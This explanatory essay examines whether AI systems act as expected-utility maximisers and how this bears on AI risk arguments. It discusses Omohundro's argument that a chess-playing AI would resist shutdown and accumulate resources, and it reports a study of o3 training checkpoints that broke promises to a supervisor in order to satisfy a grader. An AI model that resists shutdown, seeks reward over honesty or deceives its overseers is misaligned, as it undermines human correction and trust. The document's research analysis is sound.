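# Are AI systems utility maximisers, and does the case for AI risk depend on it?

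## What a utility maximiser is, and how the idea entered AI safety

A utility maximiser is an agent that gives every possible outcome a number, weighs those numbers by how likely each outcome is, and picks the action with the highest average. The idea comes from economics and from decision theory, the study of how an agent's choices should fit its beliefs and preferences. From the late 2000s, people writing about the dangers of advanced AI used it as their standard picture of a very capable system, and much of the early argument that such a system would resist human control started from this picture. Critics have since disputed it on several grounds. Judging the dispute requires care over terms, because "AI is a utility maximiser" can mean at least three different things, and evidence against one may not count against the others.

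### Lotteries and expected utility

A lottery, in this literature, is a set of possible outcomes with a probability attached to each. Any action with an uncertain result is a lottery in this sense. A utility function u gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. To get the expected utility of a lottery L, multiply the utility of each outcome by its probability and add up the results:

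EU(L) = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₙu(oₙ)

An agent maximises expected utility if it always takes the available lottery with the highest EU.

A choice between gambles depends on how far apart the outcomes' utilities are, so ranking the outcomes is not enough to settle it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of two lotteries, one with even odds of utilities 2 and 4, and the other with even odds of 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so a utility maximiser picks the first. Changing the 5 to 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order but raises the second average to 5, so the maximiser picks the second instead. In 1926 the philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed working out the distances between utilities from the gambles an agent would accept.

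### The theorem

In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern (VNM for short) worked out exactly which preferences over lotteries a utility function can capture. Write A ≽ B when the agent likes A at least as much as B, A ~ B when it is indifferent, and pA + (1−p)C for the lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise. A, B and C can be plain outcomes or lotteries themselves. For a piece of software, "likes" need mean no more than a standing disposition to choose one thing over another. The four VNM axioms are:

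- Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both. The agent can rank every pair, if only as a tie.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. An agent that breaks this by going round in a circle is open to a money pump, a series of trades that each look acceptable and together leave it worse off.
- Continuity: if A ≽ B ≽ C, then for some probability p, pA + (1−p)C ~ B. Some mixture of the best and the worst exactly matches the middle.
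- Independence: for any C and any p above 0, A ≽ B if and only if pA + (1−p)C ≽ pB + (1−p)C. Mixing the same third thing into both sides, in the same proportion, changes nothing.

The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u on outcomes such that, for any two lotteries L and M, L ≽ M exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(M). The theorem assumes that the agent treats a lottery over lotteries as the simple lottery with the same overall probabilities. The function is unique except for its scale and zero point, so u can be replaced by au + b for any positive a and any b, but by no other function. A VNM maximiser is an agent whose preferences satisfy all four axioms.

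Suppose a program that routes parcels ranks three outcomes from best to worst: the parcel arrives today, arrives tomorrow, or never arrives. We assign "today" a utility of 1 and "never" a utility of 0. By continuity, some gamble between those two ranks equal to a certain arrival tomorrow. If that gamble is a 60% chance of today and a 40% chance of never, its expected utility is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, so "tomorrow" also has a utility of 0.6.

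That number determines what the program will choose in cases it has never faced. A van offers an 80% chance of arrival tomorrow and a 20% chance of loss, while a drone offers a 50% chance of arrival today and a 50% chance of loss. The van is worth 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 and the drone 0.5, so the program sends the drone. The same answer follows without utilities. The program treats "tomorrow" as interchangeable with a 60% chance of "today", and independence allows one to replace the other in the van's lottery. The van then offers a 48% chance of "today", compared with the drone's 50%. Changing the scale doesn't change the choice. If "never" is 1 and "today" is 5, "tomorrow" becomes 3.4, so the van scores 2.92 and the drone 3.

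The 0.6 records the program's attitude to one gamble. It does not measure satisfaction, and comparing it with another agent's 0.6 is meaningless.

The axioms look mild, but they rule out some choices that people make. The economist Maurice Allais gave the best-known example in the 1950s. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. No utility function fits both preferences. If u($0) is set at 0, the first preference requires 0.34u($2,400) to be larger than 0.33u($2,500), and the second requires it to be smaller. Together, the preferences violate the independence axiom, because the two pairs of options differ only in a 66% chance of an outcome that both options in a pair share,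 which is $2,400 in the first pair and nothing in the second.

Completeness raises a different doubt. It is not obvious that an agent must be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty. The agent may have a preferential gap, which means that it prefers neither option and that a small improvement to either one would not change this.

### Three claims in one phrase

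Someone who calls an AI system a utility maximiser may mean that it computes a utility function internally. Its code or learned weights would then contain a part that scores outcomes, a part that estimates probabilities, and a procedure that combines the two and compares the totals. This is a claim about mechanism, so in principle researchers could refute it by examining the system's internals.

It is easy to mistake facts about training for evidence of this claim. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by scoring its actions with a numerical reward, has something like a utility function written into it. *Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) traces the field's reliance on a single reward function back to the VNM theorem. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) and other formal work on agents also routinely use utility functions. But the reward function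 belongs to the training process. The mathematician Lionel Levine points out in *Math for AI Safety* (2026) that a system trained on a reward often does not pursue that reward once in use, especially when the new environment differs from the old.

A weaker claim is that the system can be represented as a maximiser, meaning that its choices are those that would maximise some utility function, whether or not it computes one. The VNM theorem establishes only this. Russell and Song give the example of a lookup table for perfect tic-tac-toe in *Rational Decisions*, lecture slides for Berkeley's introductory AI course. The table lists a move for each position and contains no utilities or probabilities, but it plays exactly as a perfect maximiser would.

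Without further conditions, nearly everything can be represented as maximising a utility function. For example, any behaviour maximises a constant utility function, which gives every outcome the same number. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* notes that such a description avoids false predictions only because it makes no meaningful ones. The claim about the parcel program could have turned out wrong because the example fixed the list of outcomes in advance. Someone who could redescribe the outcomes after seeing the choices could always make the claim fit.

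The remaining claim is that AI systems, even if they are inconsistent now, will act more and more like VNM maximisers as they become more capable. Most of the older safety literature needs something like this claim, because it was about systems that nobody had built yet. The theorem does not establish it. The LessWrong essay *AI prediction case study 5* points out that even if every agent that departs from expected utility is exploitable, it does not follow that an AI will be driven to become a maximiser. The claim needs a further premise, such as that training, competition or the system's changes to itself will push it in that direction. So if a chatbot contradicts itself from one day to the next, that is evidence that it can't be represented as a maximiser now, but on its own it is rather weak evidence about how more capable systems will behave.

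### Goals without a utility function

All three claims are stronger than saying that a system has a goal in the everyday sense. A goal-directed system tends to bring about certain outcomes across varied circumstances and adjusts when something blocks it. Goal-directedness comes in degrees, and Levine sets out a rough scale from a thermostat through a chess engine to a human being. The thermostat is near the bottom because it depends on its surroundings staying as they are. If its heater were replaced with a cooling unit, it would respond to each drop in temperature with more cooling.

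A chess program does much better within its game. If one line of attack is closed off, it finds another, even against opponents it has never met. A program that uses plain minimax search, the classic method, picks the move that leaves it best off after the opponent's strongest reply. Russell and Song observe that this method needs only the right ordering of final positions, and that changing the values assigned to those positions doesn't change the best move if the order stays the same. The program ranks a win above a draw and a draw above a loss, but nothing in it determines whether a certain draw is better than a 60% chance of winning. It doesn't calculate expected utilities. Its moves are consistent with every utility function that puts the three results in that order, and the program could become far stronger at chess without that changing.

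Someone who chooses as Allais described has preferences that no utility function over those sums of money can represent, but can still save for a house for ten years, change jobs when money runs short, and end up with the house. Conversely, maximising a utility function doesn't imply pursuing a goal, since a rock "maximises" a constant utility function and pursues nothing.

Attempts to measure goals in actual AI systems run into this difference. Behavioural experiments can in principle identify an agent's goals under strong assumptions, one of which is that being goal-directed means maximising utility optimally. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) judges that these assumptions are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models. It also describes a measure of how fully a model uses the abilities it has on its task. Scores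 on this measure differ from plain performance scores, as one would expect, since a system can pursue its goal as hard as it can and still fail for lack of skill.

### From economics to AI safety

Naudé (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*, traces expected utility to Daniel Bernoulli, who in 1738 considered a coin-tossing game whose average payout is infinite but which nobody would pay much to play. Bernoulli proposed that a gambler should average the utility of the winnings rather than the winnings themselves. Von Neumann and Morgenstern gave this idea an axiomatic basis two centuries later, and in 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage extended it to cases where the only probabilities available are the agent's own degrees of belief.

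AI researchers wanted a general account of what it means for a machine to choose well, so they adopted one from economics and taught it to students. The Berkeley slides present the axioms as the constraints that make preferences rational, and the section *Preferences and Utility* in the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* likewise opens with axioms for rationality. Parkes and Wellman (2015), in *Economic Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence*, described the aim of AI research as building "a synthetic homo economicus", the perfectly rational agent of economic theory. In this work the maximiser was mostly a design target, which engineers tried to approximate and knew they had not reached.

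The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The basic AI drives* (2008) that self-improving systems of any design will tend to represent their goals as utility functions and to act more and more like rational economic agents. His talk of the same year, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), summarises the reasoning. Inconsistent preferences waste resources and leave a system open to exploitation. Markets and natural selection remove only the inconsistencies that some competitor is currently exploiting, but an AI that can inspect and rewrite itself has reason to remove all of them, as long as the repair doesn't use too many resources. At the limit, this process produces an expected utility maximiser.

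Omohundro's example was a robot built to play chess. It would resist being turned off, because it could not play chess while off, and it would try to gather resources and protect its utility function from change. Later writers used the term instrumental convergence for the general pattern, in which many different final goals make the same means useful.

Part of the argument's appeal was that it did not depend on how an AI was built, which made it very useful to people trying to reason about machines that did not exist. Omohundro said it made no difference whether the AI consisted of neural networks, theorem provers or anything else. The argument also shaped later research. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers came to treat the problem of making AI safe as one of making an expected utility maximiser safe, either by getting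 it to learn the right utility function or by finding ways around the dangers of maximisation. If every advanced AI must end up as a maximiser, a safety method that works only on other kinds of system will eventually be of no use.

The framework is still common. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 87% used utility maximisation, openly or implicitly, as part of their technical approach. A high figure was to be expected, because they drew the sample from papers citing four well-known works on human preferences and feedback, a line of research in which training against a reward is routine. A researcher can also train a model against a reward without taking a view on whether the finished model is a VNM maximiser.

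Omohundro reached the chess robot example through the expected utility theorem, but his argument that the robot would resist being switched off seems to require only that it pursues wins and can foresee that it will win nothing while it is off. So whether the utility maximiser is the right model of AI systems, on any of its three readings, is a separate question from how much of the case for AI risk would fail if it isn't.

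## The view that capable AI will come to act like a utility maximiser

This view is a prediction about future AI, so its holders can accept that today's systems are inconsistent. They expect more capable systems to waste less of their resources, and they argue that a system that wastes nothing must choose as a VNM maximiser would.

### The price of inconsistency

We can't predict what machines will do from a list of axioms alone, because we can't assume that a machine will obey them. Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, accepted this and thought it more convincing to show that an AI is worse off whenever it breaks the axioms. He therefore recast them in terms of "vulnerabilities", situations in which a system uses up resources and gets nothing for them by its own standards. He meant physical resources, namely space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do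 work). Every computation needs some of each, so waste hurts a system whatever its goal is.

Omohundro expected the rational agent of economics, which describes people badly, to describe self-improving AI much better. He had once watched a male bird mistake its reflection in a shiny car bumper for a rival and fly at it for hours, returning every day for a month. If birds had evolved among shiny bumpers, the ones that attacked them would have left fewer offspring and the habit would have died out. A self-improving AI would not have to wait for natural selection to expose such a flaw.

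A system can also waste resources when no rival or illusion is involved. Omohundro (2007), in *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*, considered two programs that share a fixed amount of memory, with the aim of minimising their total running time. Suppose one more megabyte would save the first program three seconds, while losing a megabyte would slow the second by one second. Moving a megabyte from the second to the first then saves two seconds without using any more memory. Such moves stop helping only when an extra megabyte would help both programs equally, and the system then acts as though it valued memory at the same rate throughout. Omohundro thought the same reasoning applied to anything a system can divide among its parts, including the time it spends deciding what to do.

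Omohundro gave a separate argument for the claim about mechanism, that an AI would hold a utility function explicitly in its code. Programmers may at first leave a system's goals implicit in a complicated algorithm. But a system that can foresee later versions of itself making further changes has reason to state its present goals clearly, so that those changes serve them. Otherwise a system that loves books might acquire the goal of burning them, through a random change or a malicious suggestion. Goals can be stated clearly without numbers, as in the chess program's ranking of win, draw and loss. Omohundro argued for using numbers on the grounds that realistic goals conflict. A robot that plays both chess and checkers, for example, has to decide how much of one is worth giving up for the other.

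### Money pumps and dominated strategies

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the argument its best-known form. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, asked what is wrong with preferring onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. Suppose an agent has these preferences, each strong enough that it will pay a penny for the slice it prefers, and that it starts with mushroom. A trader can then make three offers:

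1. The agent pays a penny to swap mushroom for pineapple.
2. It pays a penny to swap pineapple for onion.
3. It pays a penny to swap onion for mushroom.

The agent has the slice it started with and is three pennies poorer. No utility function fits its preferences, because onion would need a higher utility than pineapple, pineapple a higher utility than mushroom, and mushroom a higher utility than onion. An agent with any consistent ranking of the toppings would have stopped trading before it got back to its original slice. There are six such rankings without ties, and the argument gives no reason to favour one over another.

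The agent has followed a dominated strategy, meaning one that is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. Here the alternative was to turn down every trade.

Yudkowsky uses a hospital example to argue that someone who avoids waste will act as though he had something like a utility function. An administrator has $100 million and wants only to save as many lives as possible. A dialysis machine costs $100,000 and will save three lives, and a liver transplant costs $1 million and will save one. If he pays for the transplant but not the machine, he could swap them, save two more lives and have $900,000 left over. Once no such swap remains, his decisions look as though he had put a single price on a life, apart from complications with options too large for the remaining budget. If he accepts everything that costs less than $500,000 per life and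 rejects everything above $600,000, with nothing on offer in between, then any price in that range fits his decisions. He may never have thought of a price. The example therefore supports the claim that he can be represented as a maximiser, but it doesn't show how he makes his decisions.

Neither example involves chance, so neither tests the independence axiom. To do that, Yudkowsky turned Allais's gambles into a money pump. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. Suppose a coin toss decides whether such a person gets nothing or gets one of the first two options, and a switch, currently set to the certain million, determines which one. Before the toss, they are in effect choosing between a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of $5 million, so they pay a penny to move the switch.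 If they win the toss, the choice is between a certain million and a 90% chance of $5 million, so they pay another penny to move it back. They end up one penny worse off if they lose the toss, or two if they win it, than if they had never touched the switch. They make the second payment only because they decide afresh after the toss instead of sticking to their plan.

Inconsistent probabilities lead to losses too. Suppose an agent gives a coin a 60% chance of heads and a 70% chance of tails. It will value a promise of 0.8 apples whether the coin lands heads or tails at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples, so it will trade a whole apple for the promise and get only 0.8 apples back.

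Yudkowsky called these examples intuitive arguments that a theorem ought to exist, and did not present them as proofs. He relied on the statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem for the claim that an agent must weigh outcomes by probability, but critics dispute the theorem's relevance. *Coherence theorems*, a page on Arbital, the explanatory website for which he wrote the essay, gives the general pattern that if no consistent ordering of preferences fits an agent's behaviour, the agent must be following a dominated strategy. Yudkowsky found it persuasive that many different results of this kind lead to the same structure of probabilities and utilities, and that no rival structure has a comparable set of results supporting it.

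He also accepted that perfect consistency usually takes too much computation. But he argued that a machine far more intelligent than us might still act inconsistently in ways too subtle for us to notice, so it would look consistent to us. We can reasonably use this to predict the machine's behaviour when we know its goal. A weak chess player who can't find a grandmaster's mistakes should still bet on the grandmaster to win, but only because both know what counts as winning.

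### The argument in steps

Omohundro and Yudkowsky differ in emphasis, but both make roughly this argument:

1. If no utility function fits an agent's choices, there are situations in which it will follow a dominated strategy.
2. A dominated strategy costs the agent something it values and gains it nothing.
3. A sufficiently capable AI will not go on paying such costs, because it will find and repair the fault itself, or because its developers or competitors will weed out systems that have the fault.
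4. Therefore, a sufficiently capable AI will act, at least approximately, as a VNM maximiser.

The first premise is a mathematical claim, which critics attack mainly over completeness, while the third is a forecast. The first premise guarantees only that a losing situation exists. An AI may never meet it, just as people in ordinary life don't meet anyone offering to swap pizza slices for a penny. Even where the loss is real, it may be too small to justify the effort of putting every preference in order. Omohundro's proviso about repairs allows for this, and *AI prediction case study 5* notes his admission that real agents can only approximate the ideal. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on how rough an approximation counts as a maximiser.

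None of the four steps is about danger. Omohundro's argument for danger relies on what later writers called instrumental convergence. In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), he expected four drives to follow: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. By a drive he meant a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it, so he was not claiming that every maximiser must take every resource it can.

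### Pressure instead of proof

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, defended a weaker claim in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021). She was answering Rohin Shah, who had argued that coherence by itself rules out no behaviour, since some utility function fits anything a system might do. Grace agreed that this was logically true but thought it missed what matters for prediction, because coherence can make some kinds of behaviour more likely without making any kind impossible.

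Her example is an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then agrees to a $7 upgrade that adds morning classes, and later takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for less than the original $5 membership offered. An observer could explain this by supposing that the program likes agreeing to things. But suppose it actually prefers better memberships and also prefers to save money, and weighs these preferences differently from one offer to the next. Then it is wasting money it prefers to keep, and it has a reason to change, even though an outsider could find a utility function that fits its choices.

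Grace described three ways in which such a reason could have an effect: the system might reform itself, the people or selection process that produce it might favour more consistent versions, or consistent systems might outcompete inconsistent ones. In each case she expected the system to end up close to where it started. A system that trades red balls for blue ones at anything between ten and fifteen to one will probably settle on a rate of about twelve, and is much less likely to start preferring some exact and peculiar sequence of trades. She also thought that a system which has stopped working against itself will usually push harder towards its goals, much as a company achieves more under one chief executive than under three who keep undoing one another's policies.

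This version does not predict that AI systems will become VNM maximisers. Grace said that she did not know how strong the pressure is, and pointed out that humans still show Allais's inconsistency after hundreds of thousands of years. She was cautious about applying this to AI, because computers have sometimes done quickly what took humans that long.

AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a summary by Grace, lists what a system needs before it will correct its own inconsistent preferences. It must be able to detect the inconsistency and change its preferences, and the likely losses must be large enough to be worth attention. It must also treat the loss as a reason to become consistent, which it may not do. The pizza agent lost three pennies through three trades that it liked, so it could conclude either that its preferences are faulty or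 that the loss is fine. The money pump alone doesn't determine which conclusion it should draw. People tend to conclude that the preferences are faulty, and an AI's developers presumably would too, which makes outside pressure to become consistent more plausible than spontaneous self-correction.

AI Impacts also limits the argument to systems that already have preferences and at least a little goal-directedness. If that is right, coherence pressure can turn weak goals into strong ones, but a system's intelligence alone doesn't show that it has any goals.

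### What the pressure acts on

The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied that a more careful estimate of how likely AI is to be coherent would not fix the main problem. He thought the argument did not explain what it means for a real system to be goal-directed, or to be a coherent maximiser of expected utility. Grace had appealed to preferences inside the system to avoid Shah's objection. But she suggested that what makes something inside a system a preference is that it tends to produce actions favouring certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. That describes behaviour, so Ngo thought Shah's objection still applied. He said he did not know what her claim about pressure meant, and doubted that anyone did, but he did not say it was false.

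Ngo compared utility to the health points in a video game, where a character dies when its points reach zero. One could prove theorems about health points in a certain class of games, and the points have an obvious connection with real health. But a doctor who tried to design an artificial liver by maximising its health points would learn nothing about cells or metabolism. One reader objected that if similar theorems helped doctors decide whom to treat first, they would be a great advance, even without a definition of "damage". Ngo agreed about deciding whom to treat, but he worried about people using utilities to reason about how to design an AI, because the number leaves out the details that matter for design.

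Ngo's objection is stronger for some systems than for others. We can say in ordinary words what the gym program is trying to get and what it is throwing away, so Grace's argument works well enough there without a general theory. But nobody can yet list the preferences of a large neural network, so it is hard to tell which of its inconsistencies are flaws it has reason to remove and which are just different responses to different situations. We therefore can't yet use "pressure towards coherence" to predict what will change in such a system.

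### Two further defences

Some defenders respond to evidence from current models by narrowing the claim. They say it was always about systems that can steer the world on their own, as humans do but better, rather than AI systems in general. They hold that any such system must be well approximated as a game-theoretic agent, which chooses its moves according to its preferences and what it expects others to do. A hand-written bot in a shooting game is technically an AI, but nobody takes its harmlessness as evidence about more general systems. On this view, a docile or inconsistent chatbot shows only that developers have not yet built the kind of system they are aiming for.

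If this is right, any system able to steer the world will be an agent, and developers could not avoid the problem by choosing a different architecture. But its defenders have not proved it, and humans, who are the model for this ability, often violate the independence axiom. If humans still count as approximate utility maximisers, the approximation is loose, and the defence predicts goal-directed systems without showing that they will be VNM maximisers. Its defenders also need a way to recognise the ability without checking whether the system behaves like an agent, because otherwise no evidence from any model could count against their view.

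The other defence is that researchers have nothing better to use. In *Why the focus on expected utility maximisers*, a LessWrong discussion, one contributor says that researchers lack good formal theories of goal-directed systems weaker than expected utility maximisation, and so don't really know how to reason about such systems. The economist Robert Aumann developed a theory without completeness, but in it an agent's utility function is no longer unique. Suppose one utility function that fits the parcel program's preferences puts "arrives tomorrow" at 0.6 and another puts it at 0.7. The drone has the higher expected utility under the first, by 0.5 to 0.48, and the van has the higher under the second, by 0.56 to 0.5, so the theory doesn't predict which one the program will send. If the contributor is right, researchers have a good reason to keep working with maximisers, but the lack of alternatives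 isn't evidence that AI systems will become maximisers. The same contributor thinks this lack is the main reason people overemphasise maximisers.

Another contributor to the discussion gives a reason that concerns the systems themselves. A maximiser may be nearly stable under self-reflection, meaning that if it could rewrite its own code, it would leave its way of choosing mostly unchanged. Researchers who knew its utility function could then predict its behaviour even after many rewrites, or they could look for similar designs that are just as stable and easier to make safe. If the stability is real, a system that became a maximiser would probably remain one, though it might never become one.

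## The view that the model misdescribes trained and physical systems

Ngo objected that a utility number leaves out details that matter when someone designs an AI. Other critics have tried to supply those details by considering how training shapes a neural network, or what a physical machine can do with limited time and energy. They conclude that real systems differ in kind from VNM maximisers.

### What reward does in training

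Alex Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, explained why a system trained on a reward need not come to want it. He was writing about policy-gradient methods, a family of training algorithms that work roughly as follows:

1. The network receives an observation and assigns a probability to each action it could take.
2. The system takes one of these actions, and sooner or later a scoring process returns a number, the reward.
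3. The algorithm adjusts the network's weights so that actions followed by better-than-usual rewards become more likely in similar situations, and actions followed by worse ones become less likely.
4. After many repetitions, the developers stop training and use the network as it is.

Reward matters only in the third step, where the algorithm uses it to change the network. The network may contain nothing that represents reward. Turner imagines a robot whose trainer presses a reward button whenever the robot puts trash in a bin. At those moments the network is processing information about trash, bins and arm movements, so training strengthens its responses to them. Turner sees no reason for the robot to seize the button if it later works out what the button does, because training has never strengthened the pursuit of button presses. A robot that cares about clearing trash even has a reason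 to leave the button alone, since pressing it would train the robot to press buttons, and it would then clear less trash.

That last step assumes that the robot protects its present goal, which is close to one of the tendencies Omohundro expected of maximisers. So the argument distinguishes a system's goals from its reward function, but doesn't show that the system has no goals. The robot could still be a VNM maximiser with a utility function about trash.

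An obvious objection is that training selects for systems that get a lot of reward, so it should favour systems that want reward. Turner replied that it favours anything that goes along with reward just as strongly. If a robot is rewarded only for reaching a certain object, and that object is the only red thing around, training equally favours robots that head for red things. Evolution selected for genetic fitness, yet it produced people who mostly pursue other things. Some theorems show that certain learning algorithms will arrive at reward-maximising behaviour, but Turner thinks their conditions fail in the real world, where an agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

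The best reply builds on two gaps that Turner acknowledged. When a system trains on many different tasks, each task strengthens habits specific to it, but all of them could strengthen thinking about reward. A language model has also read about rewards and graders before its reinforcement learning begins, so it may already have thoughts about reward that training can strengthen.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence of something like this. The researchers studied checkpoints, or saved intermediate versions, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. A model that follows its grader, the program that scores its work, is hard to tell from one that follows its developers, because the grader usually rewards what the developers want. The researchers therefore trained two copies of a checkpoint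 on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier checkpoint the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training.

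The researchers contrasted the grader with leadership because, in preliminary tests, when they changed beliefs about only one of them, models tended to infer that the other wanted the same thing. They also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the checkpoints increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, while their choices between other authorities, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little.

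This is evidence against Turner's expectation that reward would be at most a secondary concern for a trained system, at least in coding and before safety training. It does not show that the model is a reward optimiser in his sense, a system that reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. Højmark and colleagues measured how much a model's beliefs about the grader change its behaviour, but a model could follow the grader only as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. They also point out that a model may think about graders in coding tasks and rely on a rough sense of what pleases users in ordinary chat. Such a model would seek reward without having a single goal that governs all its behaviour.

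### Values that switch on by context

Turner and Quintin Pope had already proposed that human values work in this piecemeal way. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, gives the example of someone who sees a friend smile. The smile triggers reward in the brain, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit the friend or to tell a joke. In similar situations, those thoughts then come back more readily and push the person towards the friend's company. Pope and Turner call a learned influence of this kind a shard. A person has many shards with different histories, and each situation activates only some of them. On this theory, someone could reliably seek company at a party and avoid it at work without ever having weighed one against the other.

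A system can have different goals in different contexts and still be a maximiser. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a system that has a separate reward scale for each task it might get and adds up its rewards over time. If easy tasks give more reward, it has a reason to manipulate its user into assigning them. A collection of shards needn't have a common scale for comparing contexts, so it needn't try to move between them. One way to tell the two apart is therefore to watch whether a system tries to influence which task it gets.

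Shards are easier to look for in a small network. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined a network that had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. In about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the two, three measures of distance predicted its choice 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese".

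A maximiser could produce some of this behaviour. If it valued the cheese and the corner and disliked long walks, it would go to whichever gave the better balance. But such an agent should care about the number of steps to the cheese, not the straight-line distance, and cheese just behind a wall can be a long walk away. Straight-line distance affected the network's choice even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps. Seeing the cheese nearby seems to activate the pursuit of it, much as shard theory would predict.

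Mini and colleagues also found part of the mechanism. In one layer of the network, 11 of 128 channels tracked the location of the cheese. When the researchers replaced these channels' activity with activity from another maze, the network's most likely move changed in 40% of cases if the cheese was in a different place in that maze, and in 11% if it was in the same place. They could often send the network to a chosen spot by raising one of the layer's 32,768 values, though this did not work for some spots.

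Reinforcement can also produce something closer to deliberate planning, which is a difficulty for this view. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can ruin a level with one bad push. The network was "model-free", meaning that its designers had given it no explicit model of what its actions would do. The researchers trained simple classifiers to predict, from the network's internal activity, which way it would later push a box off each square. These did far better than similar classifiers given only the board. The predictions also changed as the network processed a position. In one level, it first planned a shorter route, detected that the route was blocked, and replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers altered the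 internal plan, the network followed the altered version.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) reconstructs much of the mechanism that builds such plans. It also cites an earlier finding that a network of this type solves 4.7% more levels if it gets extra time to compute before its first move. This is consistent with Turner's account of reward, because training can strengthen a search procedure as well as a habit. A system trained by reinforcement therefore need not be a bundle of reflexes. But boxes in Sokoban move predictably, so the network never has to choose between gambles. Its planning doesn't make it a VNM maximiser, just as minimax search doesn't make a chess program one.

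### The cost of finding the best choice

Even a system built to maximise expected utility may be unable to do so. Suppose it can take any of 10 actions at each of 20 steps. There are 10²⁰ possible sequences, and a computer that checked a billion per second would need about 3,200 years to check them all. Planning becomes much harder if the system can react to what it sees. If each action can lead to one of two observations, a complete plan must specify what to do in 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 situations, and the number of possible plans has more than a million digits.

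If only 1,000 states of the world matter and the utility of a plan is the sum of the utilities of its steps, a program can take a shortcut by working backwards from the last step, which needs only about 20 × 1,000 × 10 = 200,000 evaluations. The shortcut fails if the value of a step depends on everything that came before. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Camara that agents can compute rational choices efficiently for certain simple classes of utility function but not for a large class of others. An agent with one of the harder functions can either approximately maximise it and violate the axioms, or obey the axioms and fall far short of the maximum.

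The second option is a problem for the coherence argument because it means a system can be consistent without being successful. A courier program could easily satisfy all four axioms by ranking outcomes only by the alphabetical order of street names, but it would be useless for delivering parcels.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour a standard called resource rationality, which measures how well an agent uses the computing power it has. Suppose the courier program would need ten minutes to find the shortest route, which would save only two minutes of driving. It would then do better to go to the nearest remaining address each time, even if no utility function over deliveries would fit its choices.

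Defenders of the maximiser model can accept most of this, and Omohundro and Yudkowsky expected approximation. Work on resource rationality usually keeps the utility function and adds a penalty for computation, so in a sense it only changes what the agent maximises. This is a good answer to the claim that hard problems make goals impossible, but it gives less reason to think that systems come closer to being VNM maximisers as they improve. With exhaustive search, ten times the computing power lets the system in the example plan 21 steps ahead instead of 20, and its developers will probably give it longer tasks in the meantime. Better algorithms could close the gap much faster. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that the worry might disappear if future systems had enormous resources or if P = NP, which roughly means that computers could quickly solve any problem whose solutions they can quickly check.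 Whether P = NP is an open question.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue from the same limits that most existing AI systems are best described as tools. A theorem prover, for example, stops when it finds a proof or runs out of time. It doesn't try to get more time, because it has no representation of the surroundings it would have to change. They accept that general-purpose assistants are different, since these work across many tasks and may acquire a lot of information about their own situation.

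### A machine inside the world it acts on

In the VNM framework, an agent compares lotteries and picks one, and it affects the world only through that choice. Its thinking uses no resources. Researchers call real AI systems embedded agents because they are physical parts of the world they are trying to influence. A drone that plans its route on board drains its battery as it does so, which makes all its options worse the longer it plans. Its designers could include the energy used for planning in its utilities, but working out how long to plan also takes energy, so at some point the drone has to stop without having calculated whether it should.

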